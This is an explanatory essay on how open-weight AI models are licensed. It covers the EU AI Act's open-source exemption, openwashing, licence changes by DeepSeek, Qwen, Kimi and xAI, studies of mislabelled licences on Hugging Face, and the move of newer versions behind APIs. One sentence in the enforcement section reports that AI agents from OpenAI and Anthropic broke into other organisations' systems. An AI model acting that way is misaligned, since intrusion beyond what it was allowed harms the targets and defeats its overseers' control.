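Suppose a start-up in Seoul trains a language model with 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0. That is above the compute threshold for general-purpose models and well below the one for systemic risk. Apache 2.0 grants all four rights, and the Commission accepts the kind of notice conditions it imposes. Publishing a model on an open repository does not in itself count as charging for it, and the start-up may sell a hosted version to customers who prefer not to run the model themselves.

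The provider also has to publish enough information for people to use the model, including its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the tools needed to build it into a product. If it does, it does not have to write the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

It is less certain whether the open-source exemption covers a small model that a large company makes from its flagship, often by distillation, which means training the small model to imitate the large one. The Commission treats everything a provider develops after a large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation as a technique that blurs the boundary. If the small model legally counted as a stage of a flagship with systemic risk, releasing it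 under Apache 2.0 would not exempt it. But the Commission lets providers leave out the large model's training when they add up the computation behind a distilled model, which suggests that it would not go that far.

### A flagship with a revenue condition

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and lets most people use them for free, but requires a separate agreement from businesses that earn more than a stated amount from the model. This licence does not meet the condition on use, because it requires separate commercial licences for specific uses. If the agreement costs money, the company is also charging for the model. The Commission's example of a threshold concerns user numbers, but a revenue threshold would probably be treated the same way.

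The company loses the exemption for all users, including a student who runs the model at home and may never come near the revenue limit, because the Commission looks at what the licence permits in general. Waiving the fee would not preserve the exemption, since large businesses would still need permission.

Dropping the revenue condition from a flagship model's licence might not change the company's duties. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the company must meet the full set of duties even under Apache 2.0. Revenue conditions therefore matter mostly for models between the two thresholds.

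The Commission accepts requirements to credit the author but rejects restrictions that depend on the number of users, such as a demand for additional licensing. A licence that requires only the largest commercial users to display the model's name has elements of both, so it might still qualify as open source.

### A new version offered only through an API

In the third case, a company released version 3 of a model under Apache 2.0 and offers version 4 only through its API. Users cannot download or modify version 4, so the company must meet all the ordinary duties for it, even if it calls the whole family open source. Further duties apply if version 4 has systemic risk. Version 3 can keep its exemption because the Commission allows paid premium versions alongside a free model.

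This is fairly clear if version 4 came from a new pre-training run. If the company made it by training version 3 further, the guidelines treat both versions as one model, with some weights public and others secret. Article 53 requires public weights but does not cover this case. The Commission would probably require the weights of version 4 to be public too, since otherwise a developer could publish a rough early version and keep the exemption for every later model it trained from that version.

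The further training may also count towards the 10²⁵ threshold. If it took the total above that, version 3 could become part of a model with systemic risk even though its own weights had not changed. The guidelines do not resolve this, and a company in that position would be wise to ask the AI Office.

### The Act's test and the OSI's

The main difference between the two standards is that the OSI's also requires training code and data information. Mixtral, with its Apache 2.0 licence and public weights, therefore fits the Act's test but fails the OSI's. The Act's requirement for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content narrows this gap only a little.

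The EU's test is stricter than the OSI's in some respects. A developer that publishes weights, code and data under open licences but charges for the download could meet the OSI's definition and still lose the EU's exemption. The OSI also sets no size limit, whereas the best open model in the world would probably pose too much systemic risk to qualify for the EU's exemption.

### Does the exemption reward openwashing?

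Critics worry that the Act's exceptions for open-source models give companies another reason to overstate their openness. Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *MusGO*, call open status "highly attractive" because of these exceptions, and point out that the rule on what developers must publish does not mention training data. They assessed 16 AI music generators, mainly ones described as open or associated with openness in some way. Only one had fully open training data, and six had no published weights or source code. The study shows how loosely people use the word "open", but not that the developers wanted the exemption.

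The French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist, since it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of replicating the model. It also thinks the law's special treatment of open source is largely formal, because the copyright duties remain. The second complaint weakens the first, because companies have little to gain from openwashing if the exemption is worth little.

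The Commission has not answered these critics directly, but its guidelines contain a defence. Under this reasoning, publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions already makes it fairly transparent, which justifies waiving transparency duties. The duties on data and copyright remain because an open licence reveals little about either. The rules on licences also exclude the clearest cases of openwashing, such as licences that their owners call open source but that limit the number of users.

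This defence works better for customers than for regulators. A company building a product can test published weights for itself. But the AI Office cannot learn from the weights how the developer trained the model or how much energy it used, both of which the documentation would have covered. A developer who publishes weights with brief instructions can therefore disclose less to the authorities than a closed competitor of the same size.

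### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may not test older licences such as Llama 4's for some time.

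The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, did not change the wording of the open-source exemption. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were under negotiation, noted that this delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

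The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have checked by then whether their models were general-purpose or had systemic risk.

The best-known investigation concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked them for more information, including the number of incidents and what they had changed since. No enforcement reported by early December 2026 concerned the open-source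 exemption.

Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the open-source exemption, and the AI Office has limited means of checking. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A dispute over the exemption may well begin with a customer rather than the AI Office, because the Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the Office about its provider. A company that never received the documentation it needed could argue that the developer's licence was not open source.

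## Permissive licences spread and audits test the labels, 2025–2026

Some developers gave up their custom licences before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, under the MIT licence. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in April, and OpenAI used the same licence for gpt-oss in August. Until then, many of the strongest downloadable models, such as Llama 3.1, had licences that restricted who could use them or for what purposes.

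| Model | Released | Licence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | DeepSeek dropped the list of banned uses in its earlier licence |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba dropped the limit of 100 million users that applied to some earlier Qwen models |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI added a duty for large companies to display the model's name |
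| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2 |

Thousands of people adapted these and other models and uploaded the results to Hugging Face, often labelling them "MIT" or "Apache 2.0". Researchers then began to check such labels in bulk. Labels are usually reliable when they come from the company that trained the model, but much less so on versions adapted by others.

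### Why companies chose standard licences

DeepSeek's earlier licence banned certain uses and, according to ScanCode LicenseDB, required anyone who passed the model on to include those bans in an enforceable agreement with the next user. A firm that built a product on the model therefore had to put the bans in its customer contracts. DeepSeek (2025) said it had put R1 under the MIT licence "for clear open access". This is plausible, since most company lawyers already know that licence and can approve it quickly.

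The same announcement let people train other models on the output of DeepSeek's API. The MIT licence could not have given this permission because it covered the weights, which API customers never receive. Meta had banned this kind of training for Llama 2. DeepSeek also started selling access to R1 on the day it published the weights, so the free version probably advertised the paid one, although it also let other firms host R1 in competition with DeepSeek.

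In March 2025 DeepSeek released an improved version of its general-purpose model V3 under the MIT licence as well. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reported that the company made no announcement and that the file that normally describes a release was empty. The first V3, from December 2024, had the older licence, with quite different terms.

Alibaba also gains from Qwen's popularity by renting out cloud computers on which customers can run the models. In his talk for the Open Source Initiative, Gabriel Toscano estimated that about 2.5% of all models on Hugging Face build on Qwen, more than on any other family. A user of an Apache-licensed Qwen model can reasonably rely on the licence, which doesn't mention Alibaba's separate usage policy for Qwen, although Chae and colleagues think the policy creates legal ambiguity.

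OpenAI published gpt-oss six months after Sam Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open-sourcing its technology. The larger of the two gpt-oss models performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's paid models. OpenAI kept its most capable models for its API, much as Mistral had done in 2024.

### Kimi K2's extra sentence

In July 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights and was one of the largest downloadable models at the time. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) copies the MIT text and adds one sentence, which requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" in their user interface if they use the model or a derivative of it.

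Meta requires every product that includes Llama to display "Built with Llama", and the largest companies also need Meta's permission. Moonshot requires only the usual MIT notice from small companies. Large companies must also give credit where their customers will see it, but they don't need permission or a paid agreement.

*Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights*, from Sacra, a firm that sells research on private companies, describes the release as a defensive move. DeepSeek had led developers to expect cheap, downloadable models, and Chinese companies wanted models they could run on their own machines. This is an outside analyst's inference, but it would explain why Moonshot changed so little of the MIT text, since a stricter licence would have made Kimi K2 harder to choose over DeepSeek's R1.

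The new sentence started an argument about whether the licence was still open source. In *A new kind of badgeware license?* (2025), Stefano Maffulli, who then ran the OSI, asked its mailing list for opinions in a personal capacity. "Badgeware" is an old term for licences that make a product show a component's name or logo. Kevin Fleming replied that the sentence broke criterion 6 or 10 of the Open Source Definition because it assumes that every product has a user interface. A company that used Kimi K2 inside a factory control system with no screen could not comply.

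Fontana (2025), the Red Hat lawyer who later commented on OpenMDW, also thought the licence probably failed the definition. He did not know what it meant for software to be "used for" a product, or whether a company could comply by mentioning Kimi somewhere or had to adopt the name as its own brand. He was less sure whether singling out large companies would disqualify the licence if Moonshot fixed the wording. He noted that some open-source licences do treat users differently. For example, version 2 of the GPL gives non-commercial distributors an extra way to supply a program's source code.

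Duan (2025), who studies AI licences, asked whether a developer who used Kimi K2 only to clean a dataset, then trained a separate model on that data, would have to give the required credit. The licence's sentence on credit doesn't answer this. Duan also disliked the growing practice of modifying well-known licences, and pointed out that OpenAI had published GPT-2 under a modified MIT licence too.

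The OSI never ruled on the licence because nobody submitted it. The licence would probably have the most trouble meeting criterion 5, which bars discrimination against persons or groups. The revenue limit matters more than the user limit, since a company with $20 million in monthly revenue is far smaller than the firms that Meta's condition affects.

### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company, appeared to ignore Moonshot's condition. It sells a well-known code editor in which AI models write and correct programs. On 19 March it released its own model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model whose licence has the same condition with the newer model's name.

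VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn made the discovery by intercepting the editor's requests to Cursor's servers and finding a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot's own staff.

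Cursor quickly confirmed the connection. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said that it "was a miss" not to name Kimi in the announcement. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and that Cursor had done the rest. The later *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes how Cursor trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, before using reinforcement learning.

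Cursor was almost certainly large enough for the condition to apply. The newsletter Natural 20 cited reported revenue of $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the limit. The amount of further training doesn't clearly exempt Cursor either, because the condition covers derivative works and Cursor started from Moonshot's weights.

But Cursor may not have been using the public licence. Robinson wrote that the company was following the licence through its partner, according to Dataconomy. That partner, Fireworks AI, hosts models for other companies. The next day, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model under an "authorized commercial partnership" with Fireworks, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The owner of a work can offer one customer different terms from those it offers the public. If Moonshot's agreement with Fireworks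 waived the credit requirement, Cursor did not break any licence by leaving the credit out.

None of the companies published that agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the licence's attribution requirement. VentureBeat reported that the use was commercially licensed and suggested that Cursor might not at first have met that requirement. Both could be true if the agreement kept it. The public licence requires the name in the interface, so even a full description in a technical report would not satisfy it.

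Moonshot had little reason to complain, since its model's use in a famous American product was good advertising. The criticism came mostly from developers and journalists, who thought Cursor had passed off a Chinese company's work as its own. Cursor's customers had a more practical complaint, because some firms need to know where the parts of their software come from and could not have learned this from the announcement.

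### Rakuten and the missing MIT notice

Two days before Composer 2 came out, the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a free Japanese-language model with about 700 billion weights. It developed the model with money from a government programme and released it under Apache 2.0. In the announcement, Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" but named no other company's model.

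KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported within days that the model's configuration file listed it as DeepSeek V3 and that its dimensions all matched. The site also said that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT licence from the files and added a notice only after people complained.

Rakuten was free to adapt DeepSeek's MIT-licensed model and release its version under Apache 2.0. The MIT licence's only condition was that Rakuten keep DeepSeek's copyright notice and the licence text with the files. If the report is right, Rakuten did not do so.

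The case would be more serious if Rakuten had started from the first version of V3, whose licence banned certain uses and would have required Rakuten to pass the bans on. Releasing that version under Apache 2.0 would have removed restrictions that only DeepSeek could lift. KOCPC describes V3 as MIT-licensed, which is correct for the versions DeepSeek has published since March 2025.

### How a restriction gets lost

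Suppose a hobbyist called Mira wants a model that writes love stories. She downloads Gemma 3, which is covered by Google's old terms. These ban certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to include the terms and impose the same limits. Mira fine-tunes the model on a few hundred romance novels and uploads the result to Hugging Face. She wants people to use her work freely, so she enters "apache-2.0" in the licence field.

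A small company finds Mira's model and asks its lawyer whether Apache 2.0 allows commercial use of any kind. The lawyer correctly says it does, and the company builds a sexual chatbot. But Mira could license only what was hers, at most her changes to the weights. Google had never given her permission to use Gemma 3 for sexual chatbots, so her Apache licence could not give the company that permission.

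The company never agreed to Google's terms, so Google could probably sue it only if copyright protects weights. In that case the company would be liable even though it acted in good faith. It would probably be unable to recover anything from Mira, because Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty against infringement.

If another developer then compresses Mira's model to run on a phone and copies the licence label along with the name, Google's terms don't appear on the new page. Hugging Face has a field for the model an upload is derived from, so a careful user could trace the phone version back to Mira's model and then to Google's, but only if both developers filled in the field.

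Mira could have avoided the problem by labelling her model with Gemma's terms and including a copy of them. She could still have put her own training script under Apache 2.0. If she had started from Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache 2.0, her label would have been correct.

Large companies can confuse users in the same way. DeepSeek announced R1 and six smaller models that it called "fully open-sourced", with the slogan "Distill & commercialize freely!" It had made the smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. According to the hosting company Modular, they come under Apache 2.0 or the Llama 3 licence, depending on which model DeepSeek started from. A company with 800 million users could therefore use R1 without asking anyone, but would need Meta's permission to use the smaller models based on Llama.

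DeepSeek did include "Llama" in those models' names, so a user could guess to check Llama's licence. The word comes near the end, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although Meta's licence calls for it at the start.

### How often licences change on the way

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) measured how often developers do what Mira did. The researchers collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used the field naming the original model to build family trees. Each adapted model is the child of the model it was adapted from. The researchers compared the licence labels of parent and child in 320,065 pairs.

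The labels differed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000. Of these changes, 84% fitted a single order of licences, which suggests that they were not simply careless. Gemma's terms and the Llama 3.1 licence were at the start of that order, and Creative Commons licences and the GPL were mostly towards the end. Developers who changed Gemma's terms most often replaced them with Apache 2.0 or MIT. Many models under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use had children under MIT, which allows it.

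Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued. That is plausible, since no model developer was known to have sued anyone over its use restrictions by the end of 2024, but they did not ask developers for their reasons. Part of the cause may be that some developers accepted whatever their fine-tuning software filled in, without making a decision about licences. About 30% of the adapted models' descriptions contained a phrase such as "automatically generated", so software had written at least some of the text.

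The 14.98% figure also has limits as a count of violations, because Laufer and colleagues compared labels and did not read the licence files. Some changes are legal, such as from Apache 2.0 to the GPL, and the wrong label can be the parent's instead of the child's. In the order they found, the Llama 3.3 licence comes after MIT even though it is stricter, possibly because DeepSeek labelled its model based on Llama 3.3 as MIT and people who adapted it restored Meta's label. The figure also omits mistakes that a child model inherited by keeping its parent's label, because the study counted these cases as no change.

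### From models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied what happens when programmers use a model in their own software. They recorded the licences of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched Python programs on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They analysed the structure of the code to keep only programs that loaded a model, excluding those that only mentioned one in a comment. This left about 136,000 software projects using 6,999 models.

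The study checked whether the licences of each linked model and project were compatible. It used an existing compatibility table for ordinary software and added rules for AI licences, such as the duty to pass on a list of banned uses. Of 362,424 links, 128,568 (35.5%) broke a rule. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, like Llama's, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project with a licence of the same kind.

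Jewitt and colleagues conclude that developers are "relicensing" models under permissive terms, but their method doesn't quite establish this. A typical project contains a line of code that downloads Llama from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. The MIT licence in the project's folder covers the programmer's own code. The folder doesn't contain the weights, which each user gets from Meta's page after accepting Meta's terms.

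Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of projects that used companies' API services also had permissive licences. A programmer who publishes an MIT-licensed program for sending questions to ChatGPT does not put ChatGPT under MIT. Projects that include a copy of a model's weights are different, but their study did not count them separately.

The result also depends heavily on the rules used to judge compatibility. The share of conflicts fell from 35.5% to 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility table, which was made for ordinary software and doesn't cover AI licences. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably object that this table misses real obligations, but the difference comes almost entirely from their own reading of what AI licences require of an application.

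The study is more convincing as evidence of how little warning users get. For instance, someone who downloads an MIT-licensed program for analysing satellite images may not notice that it runs on a model whose owner bans military use. These conflicts are usually easy to fix. By the study's estimate, choosing a compatible licence for the project would resolve 86.4% of them, and in many other cases the programmer could add the model's terms to the project's documentation.

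### Labels with no licence behind them

Among the models that Toscano found by searching for "open" and "open source", nearly 60% had no licence, though the summary of his talk also gives the share as about half. The share for the whole site is similar, at about 62% by the counts of McDuff and colleagues. If both figures are roughly right, developers who describe their models as open are hardly more likely than others to license them.

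Licences are more common among the most popular models. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence on 85% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0, covered 61.4% of the 500, and custom licences with a list of banned uses covered another 17.8%.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for the actual licence documents behind the labels on web pages. They traced chains from a dataset to a model to an application, and kept those in which all three were labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, another short permissive licence. They then searched the files with software that recognises licence texts.

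Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% did not include the full text of the licence named on their label. Only 132 models, or 3.2%, had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications, which were on GitHub, 74.2% had both. The difference is probably because GitHub users expect to find a file called "LICENSE" in every project, while Hugging Face users choose a licence from a list and rarely add a file. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Only 7 of 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent publishers, including Google and Microsoft, had both.

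In the 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and warn that such a model may fall under ordinary copyright, which would let only the owner use it. That seems too strong where the owner chose the label, because a company that had advertised its model as Apache 2.0 for two years would have trouble persuading a judge that a user should not have believed it. Apache 2.0 also makes the people who pass the work on responsible for including the licence text, which they can copy from the Apache Software Foundation's website.

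The MIT licence causes a slightly more awkward problem, because its only condition is that people keep the copyright notice, which names the owner. If the owner never wrote one, a careful company cannot comply. The missing files do the most harm when the person who uploaded the model did not own it. If Mira had kept Google's terms in the folder, the company's lawyer could have found them.

Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether applications kept the credit when the model did come with full documents. They found 2,104 links from such models to applications, and only 121 of the applications (5.75%) reproduced the model's copyright notice. As in the 2025 study, the missing notices may not all be breaches, because an application that only fetches a model does not distribute it and usually owes no notice. The researchers could trace only models whose descriptions named their training data,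 which was 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and they say they do not know which way this skews the result.

### What users on r/LocalLLaMA mean by "open"

People who run models at home know about most of these defects and often use the models anyway. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. They collected about 52,500 posts and 732,000 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, grouped the posts by topic with software, and closely read the most discussed threads on selected topics.

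Lee and colleagues call the members who insist on a strict meaning of "open source" purists, but the purists disagreed with one another. Some said that a model is open source only if outsiders can rebuild it, which requires the training data and code as well as the weights. Others, drawing on the software tradition, thought that publishing the code that runs a model would be enough. A video game can be open source even if its artwork is not, because players may supply their own, and these members saw weights as something like the artwork. Their standard would make the label nearly worthless for AI, since the weights are the part people want.

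The pragmatists cared more about what a release let them do. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", because no hobbyist could afford to retrain it, and valued the weights far more. Others pointed out that limits such as Meta's threshold of 700 million users would never affect them. They thanked Meta for models that had made many of their projects possible, and worried that arguments over the definition of open source would discourage companies from releasing more.

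Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should be more careful about accusing companies of openwashing, at least where users understand what they are getting. This is fair for the forum's members, who had argued over training data and licences for two years and were not deceived. It applies less well to other people, such as a purchasing manager who reads "open source" in a press release, has not followed those arguments, and may work for a company large enough for the licence conditions to matter.

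The study describes enthusiasts, and one researcher coded all their comments. It reports its sample as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another. Its data end ten days after DeepSeek released R1, so they reflect opinion from when the best downloadable models usually came with licence conditions. Members who saw no practical effect in those conditions would have had little reason to copy them onto their own adapted models. This may explain some of the changed labels that Laufer and colleagues counted, though Lee and colleagues did not study how members labelled their uploads.

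Members gave mostly practical reasons for running models themselves. One worked with therapy patients' information and could not send it to an outside company. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Some wanted models without the safety filters of commercial services. Several distrusted APIs because the company could change the model without telling them, and one said unannounced updates had broken their work. Members also admitted that the software was hard to install and that the paid models were generally better.

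## New versions move behind APIs, September 2025–June 2026

Several members of r/LocalLLaMA ran models at home because they did not trust companies to keep an API model unchanged. They had a bigger worry from September 2025, when some of the companies whose free models they relied on began offering their newest versions only through APIs. Alibaba was the most important of these companies. It kept publishing small Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and its earlier releases stayed available, but by June 2026 people could use its best language model, latest speech model and latest video generators only on Alibaba's servers.

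### Alibaba's releases from Qwen-7B to Qwen3.7-Max

The table lists the main Qwen releases. A number followed by "B" in a model's name gives its size in billions of weights.

| Date | Model | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | Weights, custom licence with a limit of 100 million monthly users |
| Late 2023 | Qwen-Turbo, Qwen-Plus | API-only |
| November 2023 | Qwen-72B | Weights, same custom licence |
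| April 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428 | API-only |
| June 2024 | Qwen2 | Weights, Apache 2.0, except the 72B model (custom licence) |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Weights, Apache 2.0, except the 3B and 72B models |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | API-only |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235B | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | API-only |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL (images), Qwen3-Omni (speech) | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
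| About 1 April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | API-only |
| 2 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | API-only |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | API-only |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | API-only |

Alibaba offered its first downloadable model free to researchers and to companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users, as TechNode (2023) reported. Meta set a similar condition for Llama, but counted users only in the month before a release. Alibaba Cloud's limit applied whenever a product using the model passed 100 million monthly users, so a start-up whose product grew past that limit would have had to ask for permission.

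In June 2024 the Qwen team moved every Qwen2 model except the largest to Apache 2.0, a licence with almost no conditions, hoping to speed up commercial use. Alibaba kept a condition on the largest model, which was also the best. It dropped that condition with Qwen3, and could do so because by then it was withholding the weights of its best model.

Jordamøn (2026) writes in *The open-source runway* that Alibaba had published Apache 2.0 weights since 2023. However, the main Qwen models did not get that licence until ten months after the first release.

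### When Alibaba closed the Max line

Writers disagree about when Alibaba began withholding the weights of its largest models. Jordamøn calls Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, the first major Qwen model to launch without weights, and Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Hits 1 Trillion Parameters But Drops Open Source Access* treats it as a break with the team's tradition. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, dates the closed Max line from January 2025. The January date is better supported, because SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time that Qwen2.5-Max was closed, and Alibaba (2025) described the model as "proprietary" a week later.

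Alibaba was withholding the weights of some Qwen models before either date. In spring 2024 Qwen announced Qwen-Max-0428, which people could use through Alibaba's API, in its app or in an online demo. The announcement contrasted it with the Qwen1.5 models, which the team had "opensourced". Alibaba's API already ran on separate models in late 2023, when the project's Qwen page described them as "in-house versions temporarily without details provided". The Max line was closed from the start, and Alibaba first published the weights of a Max model with Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026.

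The API-only release of Qwen3-Max in September 2025 probably drew attention because the model was so large, with more than a trillion weights, and because Qwen had become the family that most developers built on. Developers lost less than the headlines suggested. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that Qwen3-Max scored just behind the much smaller, downloadable Qwen3-235B on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap was also small in 2024, when Qwen-Max-0428 had 1,186 points on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, and the downloadable Qwen1.5-110B had 1,172.

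In 2026, after publishing Qwen3-Omni under Apache 2.0, Alibaba offered Qwen3.5-Omni only through its API, which it had not done before with the Omni line. Qwen3.6-Plus got more attention but was less of a reversal, because Alibaba had used the name "Plus" for hosted models since 2023.

Free Qwen models, which were close to Alibaba's best in 2025, had also fallen behind in quality by spring 2026. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* (also DeepLearning.AI) puts Qwen3.7-Max first among Chinese language models on the Intelligence Index and describes the downloadable Qwen3.6 models as less capable.

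### Wan and Qwen-Image

Alibaba's video generators show the change more clearly than its language models, because the whole family was downloadable at first. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under Apache 2.0, and Jordamøn counted more than 30 million downloads of them. In September 2025 it released Wan 2.5 only through its API, and it did the same with 2.6 and 2.7. More than 100 developers supported a request on GitHub for the weights of 2.5, but Alibaba had not published them by April 2026.

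Image models followed the same pattern. The original Qwen-Image is still on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, but Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* lists the image generator Wan2.7-Image among the three proprietary models that Alibaba launched within a few days around 1 April. Jordamøn found newer Qwen and Wan models on Civitai, a commercial site for image and video makers, but not on Hugging Face. Visitors to Civitai could easily assume the newer versions were open like the older ones.

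The best-known Chinese video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, are also proprietary. Video seems to be one kind of AI that Chinese customers pay for, so Alibaba had a stronger reason to close Wan than to close a chatbot.

### xAI's older versions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried a different arrangement. It sold access to its newest model and published the weights of an older one later.

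| Model | Launched | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | Custom, with a ban on using it to train other models |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | None announced |

xAI published Grok-1 as a raw model that had not yet been trained to act as a chatbot, and did not publish its training data. It announced Grok-1.5 less than two weeks later. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said xAI's policy was to publish the last version once the next was fully out, and he expected Grok 2 to follow within a few months. xAI published Grok 2 six months later, after it had released Grok 4, so the newly published model was two generations old.

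Musk called Grok 2.5 open source. Its custom licence forbids using the model or its outputs to build other large models, except for fine-tuning Grok 2 itself, so the release fails the Open Source Definition for much the same reason as Llama 2. Musk also wrote that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months. That period ended in late February 2026, and there is no sign that xAI met the date.

Schoen, Vasile and Fogel call a planned delay of this kind "delayed open source publication". The Business Source License fixes the date when the code becomes open source, while xAI's users had only Musk's promise. xAI had also switched from Apache 2.0 for Grok-1 to more restrictive custom terms by the time it released Grok 2.5.

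### A firm that built on Qwen3-Omni

Suppose a firm in Lyon sells software that turns doctors' dictation into written notes. In autumn 2025 it downloads Qwen3-Omni, which accepts speech directly, fine-tunes it on recordings of French doctors, and installs the result on servers inside each hospital. In spring 2026 Alibaba launches Qwen3.5-Omni, which makes fewer mistakes but is available only through the API.

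The firm can keep using everything it has, because Alibaba cannot take back a version it released under Apache 2.0. If the firm's engineers leave, it can hire anyone else to run and adapt the weights.

The firm stops getting Alibaba's improvements. When doctors begin prescribing a new drug, the firm can teach the model the drug's name with a few hundred recordings. It can't as easily teach the model to follow two people talking at once if the newer version learned that from a large amount of audio that only Alibaba has. Programs for running models will also change, and their developers may eventually stop testing them with a model that few people still use. The firm's product won't get worse because of this, but a competitor who pays for the new API may have a better one.

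If the firm moved to the API, it would pay per word and lose its fine-tuning, which exists as changes to the old weights and can't be copied into a model the firm can't download. It would have to persuade Alibaba to sell a fine-tuning service for the new model, or do without. The recordings and the tests the firm wrote to check its notes would still be useful with any new model, so a firm in this position should look after them as carefully as the weights.

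Then there are the terms of the API:

- **Retirement.** The supplier decides how long a version stays available. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, about three and a half years after it first offered access to them, and customers had to move to something else. GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published in 2019, still runs. Alibaba gives some versions a dated name, such as "qwen-max-2025-01-25" for Qwen2.5-Max, which lets a customer keep asking for the same one. This helps only while Alibaba goes on running it.
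- **Price.** In September 2025 Alibaba charged $1.20 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output for Qwen3-Max on its Singapore service, and less in Beijing. For Qwen3.7-Max it charged $2.50 and $7.50. A customer who moved from the Singapore rate to the newer model paid about twice as much to send text in and a quarter more to get text back.
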